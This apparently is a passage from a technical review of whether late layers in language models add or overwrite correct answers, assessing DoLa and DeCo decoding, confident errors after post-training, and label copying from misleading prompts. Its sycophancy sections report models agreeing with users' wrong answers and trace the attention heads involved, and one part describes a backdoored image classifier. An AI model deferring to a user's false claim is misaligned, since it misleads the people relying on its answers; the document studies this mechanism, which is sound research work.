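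They interpret the result to mean that the model has largely settled on its response before the token rankings stop changing. If so, a large change in the late readouts, which DoLa uses as a sign that the model is adding factual knowledge, doesn't necessarily mean that the model is still choosing its response. The experiment doesn't prove this, because an intervention in a late layer has fewer remaining layers in which to take effect.

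### Near-certain errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested layer contrast on errors that a model makes with high confidence. Their preprint compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 short questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. They call a wrong answer confident if its tokens' probabilities have a geometric mean of at least 0.95:

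$$\bar{p} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right) \ge 0.95$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The five base models made 38 to 104 such errors each, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061.

The exact counts need some caution because the preprint's tables are inconsistent. Post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6% in one table, but accuracy rises on both question sets in another. Both tables show the large increase in confident errors.

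DoLa reduced LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's confident errors from 324 to 297 (8.3%) while preserving 97.1% of its confident correct answers. This was the best result among the five methods Huang and colleagues tried without retraining the model. The others included asking the model to express uncertainty and taking a vote over ten sampled answers.

Even at these rates, DoLa would probably lower accuracy in practice. On the full question set, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave 637 confident wrong answers and 10,210 confident right ones. DoLa would therefore remove about 53 errors and lose about 296 correct answers. To break even, it would need a question set with no more than about three confident right answers for each confident wrong one.

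Part of the 8.3% may not be due to DoLa. In a larger test on four other models, Huang and colleagues reran ordinary decoding as a control, and this alone removed up to 3.7% of the errors, presumably because of small differences in set-up. They tested each model on equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers, about 600 of each for the first three models and 415 of each for the last. In the table, the net change is errors removed minus correct answers lost.

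| Model | Errors removed, ordinary rerun | Errors removed, DoLa | Correct answers kept, DoLa | Net change, ordinary rerun | Net change, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 6.2% | 99.5% | +21 | +34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 80.5% | +3 | −83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 99.0% | +17 | +14 |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 0.5% | 2.2% | 98.3% | −3 | +2 |

DoLa beat the rerun by 13 answers on Mistral and 5 on Tülu, but trailed it by 3 on Llama and 86 on Qwen. An error also counts as removed if the model hedges or declines to answer, though DoLa rarely led to either here.

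Huang and colleagues then tried 24 combinations of layer, strength and scaling on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers per model. Among the settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best gained two to four answers net. Subtracting layer 20 of Mistral-7B at half strength repaired 22 errors but broke 16 correct answers, so it failed the 97% rule despite a net gain of six. Subtracting layer 30, two layers from the top, repaired seven errors and broke 23 correct answers.

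The layer 30 result complicates the late-addition claim, because subtracting that layer worked best for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. But the tests differ in many ways. For example, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score compares answers that people wrote, while Huang and colleagues selected questions on which the model was already almost certain.

Other settings failed for reasons probably unrelated to facts. Subtracting the scores from Qwen's layer 35 at only a fifth of their strength left two of 200 correct answers intact and pushed the correct token's median rank from 7 to 4,533. Huang and colleagues label this setting "raw", which suggests that they didn't rescale the earlier layer's scores. If so, those scores may have been much larger than the final layer's.

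### Why confident errors are nearly out of reach

Standard DoLa couldn't have corrected most of these errors, regardless of what the late layers did. Huang and colleagues measured the top token's final probability at the first position of the answer. For confident errors, it averaged 0.948 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.961 in the post-trained Qwen-8B. Both averages are above 0.909, the point above which a threshold of 0.1 excludes every other token.

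The definition of a confident error almost guarantees this. A one-token answer must have a probability of at least 0.95, so no rival token can pass the cutoff. In a three-token answer, the first token's probability can be as low as $0.95^3$, or 0.857, if the other two are certain. Its rivals then share the remaining 0.143, and each must have at least 0.086 to pass, so at most one can.

The threshold allows a token's final logit to be at most 2.30 below the top token's, but the correct token is usually much further behind. The gap was 9.79 on average in Mistral and 10.42 in Qwen. A gap of 9.79 means that the wrong token is about 18,000 times as probable as the correct one.

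The rank of the correct answer's first token gives a rough upper limit on how many confident errors DoLa could repair. That token ranked second to fifth in about 26% of Mistral's confident errors and 33% of Qwen's. In 69% of such cases the gap was between 3 and 10, too wide for the threshold. If every remaining case passed, DoLa could reach about 8% of Mistral's confident errors and 10% of Qwen's, and it would still need a suitable comparison layer to repair them.

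Huang and colleagues don't mention a plausibility threshold, however, and their version of DoLa has another limitation. It subtracts only a fifth of the earlier layer's logits:

$$\tilde{z} = z_N - 0.2\,z_M$$

For this to repair an error, the wrong token's lead at the comparison layer must be more than five times its lead at the final layer. With Mistral's average gap, the comparison lead would have to exceed 49, making the wrong token about $10^{21}$ times as probable as the right one in the earlier readout. The weight protects correct answers, but it also rules out most repairs. The small gains are therefore weak evidence of how full-strength DoLa would perform, or of whether late layers add facts.

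The threshold may also explain why DoLa does so little for post-trained models. DoLa can choose a different token only if at least one other token is within 2.30 logits of the top one. Huang and colleagues measured the gap between the top two tokens in Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The average gap rose from 1.26 in the base model to 1.47 after instruction tuning, 1.78 after preference optimisation and 2.02 after reinforcement learning. In Mistral-7B-Instruct it was 3.61, so at a typical first position DoLa and ordinary decoding must give the same token.

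This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, who found that DoLa barely changed TriviaQA scores. But they also found flat early readouts, which would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

Huang and colleagues trace the wider gaps to preference optimisation. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If $\Delta$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

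$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The slope of this loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which shrinks as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps rewarding a wider gap, even for a fact the model never learned.

Training Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the same data widened the gap between the top two tokens from 3.61 to 4.51. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, before falling to 2,137. Training with a version of the loss that stops rewarding the gap beyond a limit ended with 1,480 confident errors. This is good evidence that the training objective affects confidence, but it doesn't show that the late layers are responsible, because the gradient reaches every layer and the loss doesn't favour the last few.

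### Whether late layers suppress the right answer

Early readouts suggest that these models settle on an answer late, whether it is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues recorded the first layer after which the top token no longer changed. They sampled 500 confident right answers and 500 confident wrong ones from each model, except that the base models made too few confident errors.

| Model | Layers | Wrong answers settle at | Correct answers settle at |
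|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 32 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 32 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-8B, base | 36 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen-8B, post-trained | 36 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

In Mistral, the gap between the top two tokens stayed at 0.3 or less through layer 26 and then grew past 4 within three layers. The late-addition claim predicts this pattern for correct answers. But wrong answers showed the same surge at almost the same depth, so a late rise in a token's probability isn't a sign that the token is correct. The base model's few confident errors also showed the surge, so post-training made such errors more common but didn't create the pattern.

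Huang and colleagues say that late layers suppress the correct token when the model answers wrongly. Suppression implies that the token ranked higher in earlier layers, but their main evidence is only its final rank. The median final rank on PopQA was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen, and on TriviaQA it was 6 and 5. A token could end up ranked 42nd because late layers lowered its rank or because no layer ever raised it.

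They take the second view in explaining DoLa's failure. Their proof that layer contrast can't recover the answer assumes that the model never learned it and that intermediate readouts are nearly uniform across the candidates, which leaves nothing to suppress. These assumptions are plausible for obscure PopQA subjects. If they hold, these errors are irrelevant to both claims, because late layers can neither add nor overwrite a fact that the model doesn't have.

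TriviaQA is a better place to look for lost knowledge. A correct token ranked fifth or sixth out of tens of thousands suggests that the model has some relevant information. On errors from both question sets, sampling Mistral produced the correct answer 7.1% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 12.4% at 1.0. Some of these errors could be incomplete late corrections, in which the correct token was gaining probability but had not overtaken the wrong one by the final layer. But in the eight settings where Huang and colleagues report ranks, subtracting an earlier layer never improved the correct token's median rank and usually worsened it. In those samples, at least, the correct token typically wasn't the one that had gained most.

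Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell questions that the model got right from questions that it got wrong, using its state at layers 8, 16, 24 and 31. Given one of each, the probes scored the question it got right higher 73 to 82% of the time. So as early as layer 8, the state contains some information about whether the answer will be correct, even though the readouts of right and wrong answers look alike. That information may only reflect how familiar the subject is. The preprint cites the probes as evidence that the intermediate states don't contain the correct token, but they didn't test this. Testing it would take a probe trained to predict the token, or a tuned lens.

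Yu and colleagues suggest another role for the late layers, citing circuit-level studies in which upper layers amplify probabilities that earlier layers have already shaped. A small early lead for a right or wrong answer would then become a large one near the top. This fits the matching surges in right and wrong answers, and it would mean that many late changes neither add a fact nor overwrite one. To check this, one could track the correct token's margin over the eventual wrong answer through layers 16 to 32, on TriviaQA errors where the correct token finishes in the top five. If the late layers amplify an early lead, the margin should start slightly negative and become more so. If they correct the error incompletely, it should start strongly negative and move toward zero, and if they overwrite the right answer, it should start positive and turn negative.

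## Experiments in which an earlier layer beats the final one

The best evidence for the late-overwriting claim comes from prompts that contain wrong answers. Halawi and colleagues built such prompts from 14 text-classification datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news stories by topic. Each prompt gave the model up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to label. In one version all the labels were correct, and in the other they permuted the labels so that, for example, every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative review "Positive".

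"Overthinking the Truth" took early readouts at every layer of 11 models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Above the critical layer, accuracy tended to keep rising when the examples in the prompt were labeled correctly and to fall when their labels were permuted. The models were copying the mistakes, not just getting confused. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) picked the specific wrong label that the examples pointed to about twice as often after 40 examples as it did with none.

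### Removing the late layers

Halawi and colleagues also measured the accuracy of three models with parts of their late layers set to zero. The late layers are those after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 30 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's state separately. Zeroing the late layers entirely is the same as taking an early readout just before them. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

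| Model | Examples | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

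Removing GPT-J's top 12 layers raises its score by ten points when the examples are permuted, and nearly all of that gain comes from removing those layers' attention heads. When the examples are correct, removing the layers lowers the score by only 1.5 points, about the size of the standard error, so the late layers help little on these tasks even then.

The results for the other two models are much less convincing. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points could easily be noise, and GPT-2 XL's gain of 2.7 is not much larger than noise could produce.

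Results are similar when counted by dataset. Across 16 datasets, including two extra test sets, stopping early beat the full model on all 16 for Llama-2-7B, 15 for GPT-J, and 11 or 12 for each of the four Pythia models. If each comparison were a coin flip, a count of 11 or more would occur about one time in ten. Halawi and colleagues also used a different stopping point for each Pythia model (layer 5 in one, layer 16 in another), and choosing the layer after seeing the results would make 11 easier to reach. The pattern also varied with the prompt's wording. On one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell with ten of 15 prompt formats, while four showed no such peak and one gave poor results throughout.

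Even in GPT-J, late layers account for less than half of the accuracy lost to false examples. The full model is 28 points more accurate with correct examples than with permuted ones, and the gap is already 16 points at layer 16, the layer that beats the final one.

### Five heads that copy labels

Because late attention does nearly all the late damage in GPT-J, Halawi and colleagues looked for individual heads responsible for the copying. They expected such a head to look back from the new item to the labels of similar examples. In a toy task where the prompt labels vegetables as "sport", a head processing "beet" would attend to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". They scored every head for this behaviour:

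$$\text{PM}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i\;-\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's attention to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of labels. The score is high if the head concentrates on labels that follow items of the same class. Scores are low in early layers and rise around the critical layer.

Halawi and colleagues then zeroed GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. They had picked these heads using the toy task, which isn't one of the 14 datasets, so they didn't fit the choice to the test data. Zeroing the heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted examples, averaged over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct examples by 1.3 points. Removing every late layer closes only slightly more of the average gap, 42%.

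They ran the same test with two other kinds of misleading prompt. Removing the five heads closed 31.5% of the gap when the examples had random labels, and 15.1% when half the labels were correct and half permuted. When they removed five random heads as a control, the gap grew by 18.7% and 16.5% respectively. These control averages are inflated because a percentage change becomes very large when the original gap is tiny. With half-correct labels, the gap grew by 218% on one dataset but by only about 1% on average across the other 13, which suggests that removing random heads has roughly no effect.

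To check what the five heads write into the state, Halawi and colleagues also passed each one's output separately through the model's output head. On average, this raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is hard to interpret because normalising one head's output in isolation rescales it.

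A few late attention heads in GPT-J copy false labels from the prompt, and removing them reduces the model's errors. This is causal evidence, which an early readout alone can't provide. However, setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that didn't occur in training, so Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the output with its average value instead.

### Knowledge or a prior

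According to Halawi and colleagues, the model computes the right label and late layers replace it. But the prediction read from early layers might instead be a prior that doesn't depend on context, which is right in these experiments only because the prompt is misleading.

The simplest form of the prior explanation fails because Halawi and colleagues compare each label's probability with its own typical level across the dataset. A model that leaned towards "Positive" whatever the review said would therefore score no better than guessing. So the readout must depend on the review, but it could still depend very little on the examples. The model would then be labelling the review by the ordinary meaning of "Positive", as it would with no examples, and the examples would become the main influence in the late layers.

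Most of the results fit both explanations. Correct examples agree with the ordinary meaning, so late layers should do little harm. Random or half-correct labels make the examples a poor guide, so a readout that mostly ignores them should beat the final layer, and it does. Both explanations also correctly predict smaller losses than with permuted labels, because the examples no longer consistently favor one wrong answer. Compared with correct examples, GPT-J loses 15 points with random labels, 12 with half-correct ones and 28 with permuted ones.

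One test favours the prior as the explanation. Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on the film reviews and gave the model incorrect examples. Early readouts then did no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the meaning of the labels matters, and that the model isn't simply learning a new set of names. That's right, but nothing in such a prompt could show that "A" was supposed to mean positive. The early advantage therefore depends on what the label words usually mean, which a prior would supply.

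Separating the two explanations requires prompts whose context *should* override the prior. Suppose a clinic labels test reports "Positive" when they show a disease, and a prompt gives 40 examples of this. A model that stopped at layer 16 might wrongly label the reports by whether the news is good, while the late heads would correctly copy the clinic's usage. Early layers should already favour the clinic's label if they hold knowledge of the correct answer, but if they hold a prior, they should favour the label that fits the everyday meaning of "positive".

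Permuted labels are close to this case, because the examples follow a consistent rule and a model that learns it is scored as wrong. Random labels are better evidence of real harm, since there is no rule to learn and the best policy is to ignore the labels.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid something, describes a case where the user wants late layers to use the context. In the 28-layer model it examined, readouts up to layer 21 gave the target word almost no probability, with or without the instruction in the prompt. The instruction took effect, or failed to, in layers 22 to 27, so stopping before layer 22 would lose its effect altogether.

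Whole models show a similar trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added right and wrong claims to factual questions and attributed them either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of those claims would have corrected a mistake. A model that sticks to its prior resists false claims in the prompt but also misses corrections. The same would be true of stopping at an early layer that mostly reflects a prior.

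The 14 tasks all test how a model labels text it is given, and none requires it to recall facts such as who won a prize or when a treaty was signed. Even if late layers replace a correct label with one copied from the prompt, that wouldn't show that they replace correct facts when someone asks a factual question.

### Counting an answer as known if any layer had it right

Checking whether the correct answer ranks first at *any* layer overstates hidden knowledge, because every extra layer is another chance to be right.

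Halawi and colleagues took the term "overthinking" from *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019), a study of image classifiers. Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers at different depths to VGG-16, a network that sorts pictures into 200 categories, and trained them without changing the network. The final layer was right on 59% of test images, and at least one of the seven predictions, counting the final layer's, was right on 75%. They call 75% the accuracy the network could ideally reach without overthinking, but note that reaching it would require a perfect way to tell which prediction was correct.

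The best of the six internal classifiers got 59.3%, far below 75% and less than one point above the final layer. When Kaya and colleagues let the network stop at the first prediction whose confidence passed a threshold, accuracy reached 60.4% at most. The correct early predictions that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the network usually didn't stop at them.

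The 16-point difference also leaves out the images that later layers corrected. The first internal classifier was right on 24% of images. The final layer got some of these wrong, amounting to 3% of all images, so both were right on 21%. The final layer must therefore have corrected another 38%, about 12 images for each one lost.

For language models the inflation can be far worse, because there are more layers and often fewer options. If $n$ layers guessed independently among $k$ options, the chance that at least one was right would be

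$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}$$

If six layers each guessed independently among four options, the chance that at least one was right would be 82%. Neighbouring layers tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above the 25% expected from one guess.

The simplest remedy is to fix the layer in advance, or at least to report accuracy for each layer, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) does for four-option questions. Halawi and colleagues' main result for GPT-J holds up well by this standard, because they use layer 16 for every dataset and the gain is large. Researchers who prefer the any-layer count could, as a control, count how often one particular *wrong* option comes first at any layer on the same questions, and treat only the excess of right over wrong as evidence of knowledge.

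Kaya and colleagues also give a clear example of later layers overwriting correct answers. They used a version of VGG-16 that an attacker had trained to label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. A single fixed layer is therefore right on most of these images, and later layers reverse most of its correct answers. Stopping at the first confident prediction brought accuracy back to 84%.

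### When a user states a wrong answer

Work on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, bears more directly on factual accuracy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took four-option exam questions from MMLU and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average.

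They took early readouts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rescaled the four options' logits at each layer, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1:

$$\text{DS}(x)=\frac{l_x-\min(l)}{\max(l)-\min(l)}$$

Through layer 10, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulled ahead when the prompt left out the user's opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead when the prompt included it.

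The paper's abstract describes this as an override of learned knowledge in deeper layers. The late-overwriting claim requires the correct answer to lead at some layer and then lose, and the readouts don't show that. Wang and colleagues write in the body of the paper that, with the opinion present, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer".

They also swapped states between prompts with and without the opinion. Inserting the state from the neutral prompt reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced sycophancy. But they made the swap at layer 32, the network's last layer, where the state already includes everything the earlier layers have computed. The swap would therefore change the answer no matter at which layer the opinion had taken effect.

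Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, made the swap at every layer of the same model. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a user's suggestion but incorrectly after the user named a wrong option. This is a better criterion for knowledge than the any-layer count because it depends on the answer the model gives.

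In Chen and colleagues' early readouts, as in those of Wang and colleagues, all four options stay near 25% until layer 16. The correct answer then rises with the neutral prompt, and the user's answer rises with the opinion. The swaps suggest that the error begins earlier, because inserting the neutral prompt's state started to restore the correct answer from around layer 12, several layers before any option rose above the others. As a control, Chen and colleagues used prompts with no opinion in which they had exchanged the letters of two options, so that the correct letter changed for a legitimate reason. Swapping states between these prompts had almost no effect before layer 17.

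So by about layer 12, the opinion has reached the position where the model will answer, in a form that an early readout can't detect. The late layers then retrieve an answer, and the opinion causes them to retrieve the wrong one. Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to a small set of attention heads below layer 17. Removing these heads eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on neutral prompts. Eight of the top ten heads were also in the top ten for free-form trivia questions.

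Earlier layers cause these errors, although the readouts make them appear to arise late. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that the logit lens is correlational and may misread intermediate states. If a readout fails to show the opinion at layer 12, it could also fail to show a correct answer there. Averages near 25% could also hide questions on which the correct answer led early and others on which it trailed.

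Chen and colleagues found something closer to overwriting when the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer. Only four of the top ten heads were shared with the earlier case, and several of the heads carried strong information about the correct answer just as the model switched away from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer. However, the model had already given that answer in the conversation, so the information could come from the text instead of a recalled fact. The heads are also below layer 17, so this isn't late overwriting either.

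Sycophancy and the copying of false labels may not share a mechanism. In each of two models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights chosen because they supported sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users and accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, but they learned arbitrary labels from examples just as well as before. Evidence about one kind of imitation therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other.

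There is less evidence that an earlier layer beats the final one when nothing in the prompt is misleading. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses early readouts to trace where a model suppresses the correct answer when counting the characters in a word, but this task doesn't test factual recall. Huang and colleagues do test recall, and found that when the model was confidently wrong, subtracting an earlier layer usually worsened the correct token's rank. This result is consistent with later layers overwriting the correct answer, because the subtraction would penalise an answer that the earlier layer had favoured. It is also consistent with Huang and colleagues' own explanation, that the model never learned these facts.

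### What layer contrast should do to imitation

*Steering off Course* (2025) summarises the hypothesis behind DoLa as the idea that the correct answer gains probability in the late layers. When the labels in a prompt are permuted, the late layers favour the wrong answer, so subtracting an earlier layer's predictions should push the model further towards the false labels.

If a false label overtook the correct one in the late layers, subtracting the earlier layer's scores would widen the false label's lead. Subtraction would also make some correct answers wrong, in cases where late copying had shrunk the correct label's lead without reversing it. With correct examples, late copying raises the correct label's margin, so subtraction would do little harm. Layer contrast should therefore widen the accuracy gap between correct and permuted examples, mostly by lowering accuracy with permuted ones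 below GPT-J's 37.4%.

The prediction depends on the comparison layer. Subtracting a layer so early that its readout doesn't distinguish the labels would change nothing. Subtraction also cancels any fixed preference for one label that both layers share. This could raise ordinary accuracy and mask the predicted effect. The right measure would be Halawi and colleagues' calibrated one, which already corrects for such preferences.

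For sycophancy, the readouts suggest a weaker effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the four options are roughly equal at layer 16, the layer DoLa picked for this model on TruthfulQA when its candidates came from the upper half. Subtracting that layer's predictions from the final layer's should leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Subtracting those from around layer 20, where the user's answer is partway through its rise, should favour that answer. *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (2024) avoids the problem by contrasting the model's predictions for different texts instead of different layers.

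Nobody appears to have run DoLa on permuted labels. The nearest published test uses NQ-Swap, a set of questions, each paired with a passage in which researchers have replaced the name or number that answers the question. The correct response is the answer in the altered passage, even if the model learned a different one in training. If early layers favour the learned answer and late layers favour the one in the passage, DoLa should raise the score.

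It lowered the share of answers that matched exactly in all three models for which *Listen to the Layers* gives results, from 28.8% to 27.4%, from 34.7% to 32.4% and from 45.2% to 32.5%. Taken alone, this contradicts the prediction and fits Chuang and colleagues' view that late layers bring in stored facts, which would be the wrong thing to amplify here.

But DoLa also lowered two of the three models' scores on the original questions, with unaltered passages. The scores went from 52.4% to 52.8%, from 48.4% to 44.1% and from 48.3% to 39.0%. Altering the passages didn't consistently make DoLa's effect worse. It was 1.8 points worse for the first model and 3.4 points worse for the third, but 2.0 points better for the second. If a repetition penalty was on and covered the prompt, it could have lowered both sets of scores, because the answer to each question is a word or phrase from the passage.

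A more informative test would turn the penalty off and keep only questions for which the model has a strong remembered answer, as *FIDES* (2026) does when building its sets of conflicting passages. It would then measure the margin between the remembered answer and the passage's answer at each layer. If that margin shifts towards the passage's answer in the late layers, DoLa should make the model follow the passage more often, whether the passage is true or false.

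## Decoding methods that add earlier layers instead of subtracting them

If late layers push out a correct answer, adding an earlier layer's scores to the final ones might bring it back, which subtraction can't do. With a positive weight $\mu$ on the earlier layer, the margin after adding is

$$m_N + \mu\, m_M$$

When the model makes an error, $m_N$ is negative, so the sum is positive only if $m_M > -m_N/\mu$. The earlier layer must therefore favour the correct answer, the reverse of what subtraction requires.

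Suppose a model is describing a picture of a blue umbrella, and its final layer gives "green" a probability of 0.40 and "blue" 0.30. The margin of "blue" over "green" is −0.29. The table shows how that margin changes when an earlier layer is subtracted with a weight of 1 or added with a weight of 0.3, for two different earlier layers.

| Earlier layer | Earlier margin | After subtracting | After adding |
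|---|---|---|---|
| blue 0.60, green 0.10 | +1.79 | −2.08 | +0.25 |
| blue 0.10, green 0.60 | −1.79 | +1.50 | −0.83 |

In the first row, the earlier layer favoured "blue" and late layers reversed that, so only addition recovers it. In the second, late layers raised "blue" relative to the other candidate but not enough to put it ahead, so only subtraction recovers it. With two candidates and the same earlier layer, the two methods can never correct the same error.

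Adding an earlier layer can also undo a correction made by late layers, if the earlier layer strongly favoured the wrong answer. So with two candidates, a net gain from adding means that the method recovered more overwritten correct answers than it lost corrected ones. Such a gain is much closer to a test of the late-overwriting claim than a gain from DoLa is, although a biased early readout could still produce it.

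### DeCo and objects that aren't in the picture

The main method of this kind is DeCo, which *MLLM Can See?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced for vision-language models. These models feed an image into a language model as extra tokens, and they often describe objects that aren't in the image.

Wang and colleagues first trained a small classifier on each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5's language model. Each classifier used the model's state just after a phrase such as "The image contains a car" to predict whether the object was really there. For objects that the model had wrongly included in its own descriptions, the best classifier was right about 80% of the time. Accuracy was higher in earlier layers and gradually declined in later ones. This shows that the state holds information about whether the object is present, but not that the model would have named the right object if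 it had stopped at an earlier layer.

In their second experiment, they had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs, found the invented objects, and fed the text before each one back in. If the model had written "Additionally, there is a car" about a picture without a car, they fed in the text up to "there is a" and read the next-token prediction at every layer. They kept cases in which at least one true token was among the leading candidates. True tokens were clearly ahead of the invented one mostly in layers 20 to 28, and then lost their lead before the output.

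This is good evidence that overwriting happens, but it can't show how common overwriting is compared with late correction. The final layer got every case in the sample wrong, so an earlier layer could only match it or do better. There may also be several true objects that could outrank the single invented one. The description may have already mentioned some of those true objects, in which case the early layers might just be favouring repetition.

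Wang and colleagues attribute the late change to the language model's prior knowledge. When they removed the image, the invented token was still among the leading candidates in 91% of cases. But they don't report how often the true token was also among them, so the 91% is hard to interpret.

DeCo turns these findings into a decoding rule. At each token it takes the smallest set of candidates that hold about 90% of the final layer's probability. It then looks through layers 20 to 28 for the layer where any one of these candidates reaches its highest probability. With $z_N$ for the final layer's logits, $z_A$ for the chosen layer's and $p_A$ for that layer's highest probability, the new logits are

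$$z = z_N + \alpha\, p_A\, z_A$$

Here $\alpha$ is the correction strength, between 0.1 and 0.6, not the plausibility threshold. The umbrella example used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.60$, which gives the weight of 0.3. The factor $p_A$ weakens the correction when the earlier layer's confidence is low. Without this factor, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object rose from 37.8% to 41.2%.

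The rule never uses the right answer, so it avoids counting an answer as known just because any layer had it. The candidate it relies on was true 61.7% of the time.

DoLa and DeCo tend to select opposite kinds of layer. DoLa selects the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, and that prediction can be nearly flat, like those Yu and colleagues measured. DeCo selects a layer with a confident prediction. If that prediction were nearly flat instead, $p_A$ would be close to zero and the output wouldn't change.

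The table compares ordinary decoding, DoLa and DeCo, in that order, on four vision-language models with greedy decoding. The first two columns come from CHAIR, which checks descriptions of 500 photographs for objects that aren't there, so lower is better. The third gives the F1 score on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects the model finds.

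| Model | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | Invented share of objects named (%) | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 / 48.4 / 41.2 | 23.7 / 15.9 / 14.4 | 80.0 / 83.4 / 84.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 / 32.2 / 27.0 | 9.9 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 58.5 / 72.8 / 77.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 / 47.8 / 37.8 | 14.7 / 13.8 / 11.1 | 82.2 / 83.2 / 86.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0 / 46.8 / 42.2 | 12.5 / 12.9 / 10.7 | 85.2 / 85.8 / 86.3 |

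DeCo beats both alternatives in every comparison. DoLa makes three of the four models worse on the first measure, but by only 2 to 14 descriptions out of 500. The reported 10.8% average reduction matches the drop in percentage points under beam search, which tracks several partial outputs at once. Across all twelve combinations of model and decoding method, the average drop is 8.4 points.

The comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues ran DoLa with its default settings but chose DeCo's layers and strength by experiment. DeCo's descriptions may also be a little more cautious. On another set of 1,004 images, DeCo lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an invented object from 34.3% to 28.1%, but it also lowered the share of real objects mentioned from 48.9% to 47.5%. DoLa raised both, to 37.5% and 50.8%. The lower coverage probably can't account for most of DeCo's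 improvement, since errors fell by about 18% in relative terms and coverage by only 3%.

Adding layers 1 to 16 did almost nothing, adding layers 20 to 28 helped a lot, and adding layers 29 to 32 helped very little. This pattern fits late overwriting if the true word drops from first place around layer 30. But the method itself partly explains the pattern, because early layers usually give low-confidence predictions and so get little weight, and the last few layers are so similar to the final one that adding them rarely changes the ranking of words.

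There is another reason to be cautious about DeCo's results with random sampling. Adding two sets of logits that mostly agree makes them larger, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so the model picks unlikely tokens less often. With sampling, DeCo raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, a broad test of image understanding, from 23.6 to 27.9, and its maths score there from 3.5 to 11.2. A lower temperature might have produced some of the same gain. Results from greedy decoding don't have this problem, and truncation can't explain them either.

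### Correct words displaced in the last layer or two

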